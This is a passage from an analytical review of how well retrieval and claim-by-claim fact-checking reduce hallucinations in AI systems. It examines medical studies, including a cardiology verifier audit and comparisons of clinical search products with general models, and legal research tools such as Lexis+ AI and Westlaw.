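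Rewarding models for correct answers does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The test could have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

A citation that moves shows that the model places citations partly by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for answers from memory more directly by replacing a value, such as a year, with a false one in every retrieved passage. If the model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory. Six open models did so for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified. In the four largest, 89% to 100% of the claims answered from memory carried a citation, even though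 the passages now gave a different value.

Similarly, when a guideline changes, a model could give the old dose from memory and cite the new guideline beside it. But how often a model answers from memory depends on how plausible the new value is. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century.

Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim. It did no better than chance at telling which claims came from memory and which from the text. They argue that no check of support can do this, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use but can't explain this result, because the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value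 for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the others. A program that compared the numbers would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the automatic check missed the contradictions.

Whether the model relied on the passage it cites matters less if someone reads that passage. If a doctor opens it and it supports the statement, the evidence is equally good wherever the statement came from. If nobody opens it, the citation is only a sign that the model used the passage, and that sign can be false. Detecting when it is false is still impractical. The best methods compare the model's probabilities with and without the passages, but many commercial models do not provide those probabilities, and more than half of the claims flagged by these methods were sound.

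Checking that a source exists, supports the statement, and was used by the model does not establish that the source is right. A retracted trial may meet all three conditions, and the free tools that Labenbacher and colleagues tested could not reliably flag retracted papers.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim-level checking ignores where a statement came from and looks only for evidence for or against it. The usual procedure has four steps:

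1. A model splits the finished answer into single claims, such as "this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin".
2. A search retrieves passages for each claim.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, judges whether the passages support or refute the claim.
4. A model rewrites the refuted claims, and the system checks the new version, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, applied this to cancer care. GPT-4o first answered each question with retrieved guideline passages. It then split its answer, typically into seven claims, and checked each claim against seven newly retrieved passages. Medically trained reviewers judged the results:

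| Questions | False claims caught | Alarms that were correct | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system caught about half of the false claims on questions that were not used to tune it. In the real cases, improvements far outnumbered harms, though a single scientist, supervised by a physician, rated them. The 80% detection rate for hallucinations in the study's summary is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions.

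A verifier can be set up to flag more or fewer claims as false. When Vladika and colleagues raised the number of worked examples in its instructions from none to four, it caught 78% of false claims, up from 44%, but only 61% of the claims it flagged were actually false, down from 95%. They preferred the four-example version because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms.

They also compared their method with a simpler one, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without checking each claim against guidelines. On a benchmark of guideline-based cases, claim checking raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points and self-criticism raised it by 2.9. The two methods did not clearly differ for three recent Gemini models, and two smaller open models gained more from claim checking. GPT-4o marked the answers and may have favoured its own revisions. Self-criticism probably also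 helped GPT-4o more because it can add missing advice, whereas claim checking examines only what the answer already contains. In a separate rating, GPT-4o's answers scored 93 out of 100 for completeness before claim checking and 92 after it. Failing to correct omissions is a serious limitation because they cause most of the severe errors in medical advice.

### An audit of 606 alarms

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined by hand every alarm raised by a claim checker, whereas most evaluations count every alarm as an error found. They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), 100 describing a patient and 60 asking for facts. GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences and was instructed to be specific and not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a much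 cheaper model, then split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five guideline passages. GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims marked as refuted, up to three times.

The researchers ran each of four retrieval settings three times, producing 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four settings checked the same first draft. The first setting searched 525 long passages, such as whole tables. The second searched 1,035 shorter ones, with each recommendation on its own. The other two also searched the short passages, but one kept only those from the relevant guideline and the other kept only those from the relevant section of it.

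| Retrieval setting | Alarms | True hallucinations | Share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Short passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Short passages, relevant guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Short passages, relevant section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Of the verifier's 606 alarms, 284 were for true hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the guideline. In another 235, the claim agreed with the guideline and the verifier was wrong. In 50, the claim was correct according to another source and the guideline did not directly contradict it. In the remaining 37, the claim followed a different edition of the guideline. Counting every alarm as a hallucination would have given about twice the true number.

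Only 59 of the 284 hallucinations were distinct, because the same claim could come up in several settings and runs. Most of the 59 were close to correct: 25 gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six credited the guideline with something it did not contain.

### One run and three

A single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 hallucinations on average, depending on the setting. Three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the system three times when catching errors is important, at a cost of only a few cents per question.

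These percentages are hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer in each run. A hallucination that went unflagged in one run may not have been in that answer. Three runs may therefore reveal more of the mistakes the model tends to make without finding more of those in the answer a doctor receives. Checking one fixed answer three times would show whether repeated checks find more of its errors. The 59 also include only errors that the system flagged at least once, so the percentages don't account for errors it missed in every run.

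### Errors that correction introduced

In 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, the rewriting ended with no claim still marked as refuted by the verifier, which does not establish that the claims were correct. Of the 59 hallucinations, the system corrected 38 and changed 8 into weaker claims that were easier to defend. The rest included 6 that it never resolved and 4 that it replaced with a new error.

The verifier's false alarms also introduced errors. It marked 75 distinct claims as refuted even though they agreed with the guideline. When GPT-5.4 rewrote these claims, 15 became wrong and another 17 became vaguer. GPT-5.4 had instructions to fix whatever the verifier rejected, so it tried to correct claims that had nothing wrong with them.

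The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier marked as refuted. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the errors (35%). The 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 answers, which gives the study's figure of 1.7%.

### Errors that the verifier accepted

The 1.7% counts only errors that the verifier was still flagging at the end. To estimate how many it had accepted, the researchers took a sample of 300 accepted claims and had a second model judge them. It disputed 11. A physician then reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the others. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the share of accepted claims that were wrong:

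$$\frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11} \;+\; \frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89} \;\approx\; 3.2\%$$

The researchers estimate that the 14,274 accepted claims contain 452 errors, far more than the 49 that remained flagged. The 95% confidence interval is 95 to 963 errors, or 0.7% to 6.7% of accepted claims.

It also changes the picture for whole answers. Each answer had about 7.4 accepted claims. If errors fell independently, the share of answers with at least one would be

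$$1-(1-0.032)^{7.4} \approx 21\%$$

with a range of about 5% to 40%. So perhaps one answer in five still contained an error, not one in sixty. The five errors that the physician found were all small, but small errors can matter. One answer upgraded a recommendation from "should be considered" to the strongest grade, and another set a blood pressure target that left out a value the guideline allows.

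The study describes the reduction in hallucinations as roughly tenfold, but that compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Counted in claims throughout, the errors that the verifier had caught fell from 284 to 49, or by 83%. However, the verifier probably caught fewer than half of all errors. If the estimated 452 it missed are added to both figures, the total fell from about 736 to 501, or by about a third, though the uncertainty in the miss rate puts the reduction anywhere between about 19% and 62%.

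### Why half the alarms can be false

The verifier wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the claims that were not hallucinations. Half its alarms were false because such claims were so common. Let π be the share of claims that are hallucinations, r the share of hallucinations that the verifier flags, and a the share of other claims that it flags. The share of its alarms that are true is then

$$p = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

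The study's estimates give π ≈ 0.05, r ≈ 0.39 and a ≈ 0.023, so p is about 47%. If the first draft had half as many errors, p would fall to about 30% with the same verifier, so a verifier can score worse on p because the model that wrote the draft is better.

False alarms do not cancel out the benefit as long as rewriting fixes wrong claims more reliably than it spoils correct ones. Suppose it fixes a share f of the true hallucinations and spoils a share h of the other flagged claims. Checking then removes more errors than it adds when

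$$p\,f > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{h}{f+h}$$

In this study f was 38 out of 59, or 64%. Of the 101 distinct claims that the verifier wrongly flagged as hallucinations, 15 became wrong, so h was 15%. The break-even point is about 19%, so checking would have helped even if only one alarm in five had been true. But this calculation gives every error the same weight, and making one correct dose wrong could do more harm than correcting several minor thresholds would prevent.

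### How far the cardiology results apply

GPT-5.4 wrote its answers without retrieval so that hallucinations would arise naturally. A system that retrieves guidelines first would probably make different errors, and perhaps fewer. If it made fewer, the formula above predicts that a larger share of the verifier's alarms would be false, unless the verifier were also better. Vladika and colleagues retrieved first, and their verifier flagged at most 1% of correct claims outside the tuning questions, which kept its alarms reliable even though errors were rare.

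The cardiology study covered selected parts of four guidelines, and the researchers had checked every table in the corpus by hand. Few hospitals have such a clean corpus. If a corpus held an old edition of a guideline, the same procedure would flag current advice as wrong and rewrite it to match the old edition. The most accurate setting also required information about which section of the guideline each question came from.

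One physician approved the questions, confirmed the hallucinations and reviewed the accepted claims. Nobody measured whether a second physician would have agreed. Of the flagged claims, the physician checked only those that the researchers thought were hallucinations, so some of the 235 alarms that they attributed to verifier error may have been justified.

### Does a second verifier add independent evidence?

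Two verifiers are most useful when they make different mistakes. Vladika and colleagues found that taking several verdicts from the same model with the same instructions brought no significant gain and reduced the share of false claims caught.

Masimov and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5.4, to judge the 606 alarms again. It refuted 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had wrongly flagged. Among the 300 accepted claims, it had wrongly disputed only about 3%. If the two models' mistakes were independent, it should have wrongly refuted only about six of the 235 claims.

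The large overlap has several possible causes. Both verifiers had the same instructions and the same five passages, so a misleading or incomplete passage would mislead both. Some claims are hard for any reader, and some of the 113 may have been real errors that the audit misjudged. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so whatever error produced a false claim might also affect its verification. The study can't separate these causes, but two models reading the same evidence do not provide two independent checks.

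The second model was still somewhat useful. If the system had acted only when both models refuted a claim, 61% of its alarms would have been correct instead of 47%, but it would no longer have caught 50 of the 284 hallucinations. Varying the evidence also helped. When the first verifier refuted a claim in all four retrieval settings, the claim was a hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when it refuted the claim in only one.

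A simple program might be a more independent check than another language model, because it fails in different ways. The researchers estimate that a program that checked the numbers and the wording of recommendations in each claim against the guideline would have caught four of the five errors the physician found. It would miss a correct number applied to the wrong group of patients.

Disagreement between verifiers can also show a human reviewer where to look. Of the 11 accepted claims that the second model disputed, three (27%) were wrong, compared with 2% of the rest, although these rates are based on only five errors. By the study's weighting, the sample of 300 probably contained nine or ten errors, so a reviewer who read only the disputed claims would have missed the roughly two thirds that were in claims both models accepted.

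## Do clinical search products give safer advice than general models?

Researchers built most of the systems in the experiments above for a single test. Doctors more often use finished products, in which a company has already chosen the model, corpus, search method and instructions. Companies often promote these products as safer than general-purpose models, but two large studies in 2026 reached opposite results on this question. One rated the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini above two leading products. The other found the lowest rates of severe error in four products, including one that the first study also tested.

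### OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI

OpenEvidence, launched in 2022, retrieves passages from curated medical sources and answers with citations. According to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, the company reports that over 40% of US physicians, or about 400,000, consult it daily. Vera Health, a competitor, describes it as free and funded by advertising, with agreements to use content from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. TechTarget reported that a funding round in early 2026 valued the company at $12 billion.

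UpToDate Expert AI is a paid product that draws its answers from UpToDate, the reference work that supplied the drug questions for ClashEval. Vera Health dates the product's launch to September 2025.

Outsiders know little about how either product works, including which instructions the model receives and how the search ranks passages. Doximity gives a little more detail about its rival product, Ask. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) describes a daily updated index of millions of publications, medical calculators, structured drug information, and physicians whose corrections feed back into later answers. Any of these parts could be the reason such a product does well, so comparing finished products can't isolate the effect of the search the way trials of one model with and without retrieval can.

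### General models ahead

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues compared both products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026).

The first test used 500 licensing exam questions from MedQA. Gemini answered 97.4% correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Another test used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria from physicians, and a third used 100 real queries from clinicians.

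| System | HealthBench score | Real queries, average rating from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The results on real queries are the best evidence. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions. The three general models also graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote, although they were also being tested. A peer reviewer objected to this, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat the results on real queries as their main finding.

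Clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had entered these queries into the hospital's private version of GPT while caring for patients. Twelve US physicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians rated each answer, and their individual scores often differed by a point, but all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two products. The products did about as well as Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears with Google's search results.

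The study's findings on safety are less clear. Raters flagged harmful answers and hallucinations at rates that did not differ significantly between systems (P = 0.55 and P = 0.42, respectively). The systems may still have differed in safety, because a test with 100 queries would usually miss a difference between harm rates of 3% and 6%. The general models did receive higher safety scores, but a top score required unprompted warnings and advice on when to seek urgent help, so the scale also rewarded thoroughness.

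Raters could also explain low scores in a note. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted 101 of these notes by type of error and counted 33 mentions of a safety-critical omission. OpenEvidence accounted for 12 of these, Google AI Overview for eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude for four each, UpToDate for three and Gemini for two. Raters mentioned a factual error by OpenEvidence only four times. The notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so the counts are weak evidence, but they suggest that OpenEvidence's answers more often left something out than stated something false.

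UpToDate declined 19% of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence declined between 1% and 3%. The rate alone does not show how many of these refusals were appropriate.

Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that the general models' size, training to follow users' wishes and reasoning across subjects may matter more than tuning for medicine. This is conjecture, since they acknowledge not knowing the products' architecture. The study did not compare retrieval with memory, because the general models had search switched on. OpenEvidence's lowest average score was 2.84, for clarity, which the researchers attribute to poor communication rather than a lack of knowledge. If so, the way the product writes its answers may matter more than its search. The study also did not compare the quality of citations, although checkable references are a large part of what these products offer doctors.

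### What NOHARM measures

NOHARM, the benchmark behind the earlier figures on omissions, measures safety more directly. Wu and colleagues chose 100 cases across ten specialties from written requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They made ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks including the originals.

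For every case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the same extreme rating. An automatic grader then matched each system's advice to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

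The four clinical search products had the lowest rates of potentially severe error among the 24 systems. Across all 24, these errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases and came mostly from omissions. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system's advice did.

The benchmark's main score combines two measures. Precision P is the share of a system's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, and recall R is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. Severe, moderate and mild items carry weights of 24, 8 and 1. The score is

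$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm and four whose omission could cause mild harm, for a total weight of 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer with only the severe action and one moderate action has a recall of 32/44, or 73%. An answer with everything except the severe action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%. If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, the first scores 0.84 and the second 0.63, even though the first lists two actions and the second lists six, because the severe action has more weight than the other six combined.

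On this score, the four products as a group beat the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best openly available one. This held for all three forms of instruction that Wu and colleagues tried. The products scored highest when given only the case. When the instructions asked for complete advice in 200 or 500 words, the general models improved and the products got worse, probably because the companies had already tuned their own hidden instructions. Every system scored lower on the reworded variants, but the products' scores fell less.

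### How firm the NOHARM result is

The variants make the benchmark look larger than it is. A system that misses an action in one version of a case will often miss it in the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation ρ between outcomes from the same case at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1100}{1 + (11-1)\rho}$$

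which gives between 116 and 183. A severe error rate of 2.9% then rests on the equivalent of three to five independent cases.

Readers have good reason to ignore the rankings that the companies advertise, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four products. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) names the four as AMBOSS's own LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, and claims first place for LiSA with the 2.9% rate. Mullie, Doximity's head of medical AI, claims that Ask outperformed OpenEvidence.

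The lead over general models is more convincing, partly because the most likely biases would have favoured the general models. Eight general models had drafted the lists of possible actions, and Google's models did the grading, so answers written in the style of a general model might have matched the lists more easily. Other features of the study could have favoured the products. Wu and colleagues asked companies for access to their programming interfaces, and those that expected a poor result may have been less willing to take part. UpToDate Expert AI was not among the four products tested. The paper also says that the products search for sources but does not mention search for the general models. If the general models worked without it, retrieval could account for some of the gap.

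The grader was also strict. It often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which a doctor might have supplied without help. The cases were outpatient puzzles, mostly of low urgency, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward, where a wrong dose can do harm within hours.

General models can narrow the gap with extra checking. Wu and colleagues found that having a model from a different developer review the advice raised the score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. But the order of the models mattered, because a weak final reviewer could make good advice worse.

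The lead is also recent. In the benchmark's first version, from December 2025, the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and an earlier version of AMBOSS's LiSA made 11.9, according to PPC Land. These numbers are not comparable with the later ones because the benchmark changed between versions.

### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence responded to the *Nature Medicine* study by demanding a retraction and a public apology. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company's two main complaints were that the general models had probably seen the public test questions in training and that the NYU researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product, and it had refused. UpToDate objected that outsiders could not reproduce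 the sample of real queries and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for judging answers.

Eric Oermann, a senior member of the NYU team, replied that the researchers stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the hospital and the journal required. He declined to comment further.

The complaint about training data is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't apply to the private queries, where the general models also won. A conflict of interest could have influenced the test's design, but it seems less likely to have influenced the 12 physicians, who did not know which system they were rating. UpToDate's objections are stronger. The researchers published only a sample of the queries, and the physicians had no list of what a good answer should contain, so they could easily have missed omissions.

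### A rival study with OpenEvidence's help

Later in June, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. The study compared OpenEvidence with three general models that could search the web, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. For each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one on five measures.

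The main result was each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Most of its accuracy wins were narrow, and its lead shrank to 9.6 points when the researchers counted only answers that a physician had called "much better".

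OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers had no ties to the company, set their analysis plan in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. The sample is more open to bias than the analysis, because OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Just over half of the respondents had an OpenEvidence account and might have recognised or preferred its style. However, physicians without an account also favoured it on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders.

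A third of the physicians saw citations with the answers. In this group, OpenEvidence led on ease of checking by 59.7 points, while Claude scored −34.0. This is the only one of the three studies with evidence about sources, and that evidence consists of physicians' impressions. The median physician spent about two minutes on a comparison, hardly enough time to read two answers and open their references. The tests of citations showed that a reference can look authoritative without supporting the sentence beside it.

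The study did not include harm among its five measures, so it is stronger evidence that doctors prefer OpenEvidence's answers than that those answers are safer.

### Explaining the disagreement

OpenEvidence is the only product that appears in all three studies, which differ in almost every other respect:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
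| Source of the main questions | A hospital's private GPT | Requests to specialists | OpenEvidence |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser | Programming interface | Programming interface |
| Dates of OpenEvidence's answers | September 2025 and February 2026 | May to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Main outcome | Ratings of quality | Harmful errors and omissions | Preference between two answers |
| Higher scores | General models | Clinical products | OpenEvidence |

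The studies conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. Physicians who rate an answer as a whole may reward it for being clear and pleasant to read even if it omits a test the patient needs, an omission that a checklist would detect. The NYU study found no significant difference in harmful content, so on harm it doesn't directly contradict NOHARM. But the difference in outcomes cannot explain why physicians preferred general models in one study and OpenEvidence in another.

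The source of the questions may have mattered more. Vishwanath and colleagues took their queries from doctors who had chosen to ask GPT, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from doctors who had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask the two systems different kinds of question. Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on NOHARM, told Spichak he used OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Each study may therefore have favoured the system its questions came from.

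Both studies used HealthBench, which allows a rough comparison. OpenEvidence trailed the three general models by 14 to 25 points in the NYU study, but physicians in the later study preferred its accuracy on 187 HealthBench questions by a margin of 14.1. The source of the questions cannot explain this reversal. The judges also differed, since models graded the answers in the NYU study. But when Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, so automatic grading may have affected the size of the gap in the NYU study, but it probably did not create it.

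The way researchers accessed the products is a plausible cause. A browser version may shorten or format its answers differently from a programming interface. Wu and colleagues entered some NOHARM cases by hand into the products' ordinary interfaces, and these manual scores were lower than the programming interface scores wherever they had both. They had done most of the manual testing a few weeks earlier, so product updates could also be responsible. If the browser version is worse, a hospital should give its results more weight, because it is the version most doctors see.

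Timing probably contributed as well. The NYU team queried the general models in February 2026, but collected some answers from OpenEvidence in September 2025 and some from UpToDate that November, soon after its launch. The team's first preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), had compared the same products with older general models. If the team reused any of the products' answers, it compared them with answers from newer general models. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence has since reported that a newer version of its model answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly, while three recent general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. These scores are too close for the exam to distinguish the systems, and a product's 2025 result is a poor guide to how its current version performs.

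Instructions seem less important, since they changed the size of the products' lead in NOHARM but never reversed it. Limited instructions may still have inflated OpenEvidence's lead in the later study. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little guidance beyond the question, and such guidance improved general models' results in NOHARM.

No single explanation fits all the results, and nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. A fairer test would take questions from both OpenEvidence and a general chatbot, put them to every system in the same week through both kinds of interface, and mark the answers against a checklist of necessary actions. Until someone runs such a test, the main evidence that clinical products are safer is NOHARM. It is reasonable evidence that the four products omitted fewer critical actions in outpatient consultations, but it doesn't cover UpToDate or urgent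 care.

### The same product, first and seventh

A Chinese benchmark shows how much the ranking can depend on the task. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence, the Chinese medical model Baichuan-M4 and eight general models. Some tasks included an explicit clinical question and the facts needed to answer it. Others provided a patient's full laboratory report, and the model had to recognise the problem itself. The score was the share of available points earned, and an answer with a safety-critical error got no points.

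On the explicit questions, Baichuan-M4 came first of the ten with 0.658, and OpenEvidence came seventh with 0.363. On the laboratory reports, OpenEvidence came first with 0.447. It was accessed through its web interface, so browser access does not always lead to a low rank.

It led on the laboratory reports partly because it was better than every other system at calculating clinical scores and applying the right rule to the patient. All ten systems were poor at recommending what to do next, with an average score of 0.160. The questions were in Chinese and the criteria mostly followed Chinese guidelines, so the low scores may partly reflect points lost for following foreign guidelines. The systems differed little in avoiding the specific dangerous errors on the benchmark's list, with scores between 0.926 and 0.982. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results do not settle whether medical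 systems are better than general ones.

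## Does retrieval stop false statements in legal research?

Lawyers can buy products that work much like OpenEvidence. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both introduced chatbots that search the company's own databases and answer with linked citations. The companies promised in some of their advertising that retrieval would end hallucinations. When outsiders tested the products in 2024, hallucinations were less common than in answers from GPT-4 alone, but far from rare.

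### What makes a source the right one

Ranking passages by similarity does not show whether a court has to follow them, because that depends on which court decided the case, where and when. A ruling by Missouri's highest court on Missouri law binds the state's lower courts, but a judge in Kansas need not follow it. A later court may also overrule the decision, which leaves the original text unchanged.

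Court opinions that apply an overruled doctrine can far outnumber those that reject it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review for lawyers, gives the example of the Chevron doctrine, which required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. OpenAI's o3 applied the doctrine in a law school exam, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Retrieval could correct this error, but only if the search ranks the one decision that ended the doctrine above four decades of opinions that applied it.

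Hallucination rates also vary by place, for similar reasons. LLRX describes a study in which Curran and colleagues gave three general-purpose models the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The models hallucinated in 45% of answers about Los Angeles, 55% about London and 61% about Sydney, probably because their training data contained less local law for London and Sydney.

Even when retrieval finds the right case, most of the text has no authority. A judgment sets out the facts, each side's arguments and often a lower court's reasoning that the judges go on to reject. Only the holding, the court's own ruling on the legal question, binds other courts. A passage cut from the middle of a judgment may state a rule clearly without showing that it was only the losing side's argument.

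Choosing what to search for may also require legal analysis. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. A Thomson Reuters product retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The legal issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have identified before searching.

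Federal appeals courts in different regions may disagree on a legal question, or no court may have ruled on it. A system should then report that the law is unsettled. But it can also report disagreement where there is none. LexisNexis's product described the test for one kind of employment claim as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It had found cases on both sides, but one was a recent controlling decision, and the others were older rulings by lower courts.

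### Lexis and Westlaw in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three products between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searched their companies' large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only guides by the company's editors. For comparison, GPT-4 answered without searching any documents.

Each system received 202 questions: 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depended on place or date, 22 that contained a false assumption, and 30 that asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the list before the main test so they could not later pick questions that made the products look bad. They checked the answers and cited sources by hand.

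An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals and true statements without a citation counted as incomplete. The source also had to apply to the question. A faithful summary of a retrieved case from the wrong state still counted as a hallucination, although a test that only compared the answer with the retrieved text would have passed it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues for a similar standard that considers the place, the date, the court and the stage the case has reached.

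| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Average length in words, without refusals | 219 | 350 | 175 |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers. Practical Law's low hallucination rate is misleading because it left most questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis.

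Westlaw's answers were the longest, and a longer answer has more places to go wrong. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, and independently of one another, the share of its answers with at least one error would have been about

$$1-(1-0.17)^{350/219} \approx 26\%$$

Length might therefore explain about half of the gap between 17% and 33%.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, partly to test the companies' claims, and they warn against treating these rates as the error rate for everything lawyers ask. Grading the answers also required judgement. Another grader, who marked 48 of them without seeing the first marks, agreed with those marks 85.4% of the time.

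The comparison with GPT-4 may overstate the benefit of retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it less likely to express uncertainty. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on a version of GPT-4, so its ten-point advantage is the closest the study comes to testing one model with and without retrieval. But Thomson Reuters had also added its own instructions and processing, either of which could have changed the result.

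### A real case and an imaginary judge

A false answer can include a genuine citation. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia.

The case is real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The answer then contradicted itself by suggesting that a third judge, Ellis, had written it. The opinion was also not notable, since it was unpublished and only one decision outside the same litigation had cited it.

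Magesh and colleagues think the search retrieved the wrong document because its text was similar to the question. The plaintiff was called William Luther, and the word "judge" appears nine times in an order of about 900 words, so the order's embedding was probably close to the question's. The search returned the closest match it had, and the model based its answer on it. A useful reply would have been that the database contained no judge of that name.

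A program that checked only whether the case existed would have passed this answer. Checking each claim against the opinion might have caught the error, because the opinion names its author.

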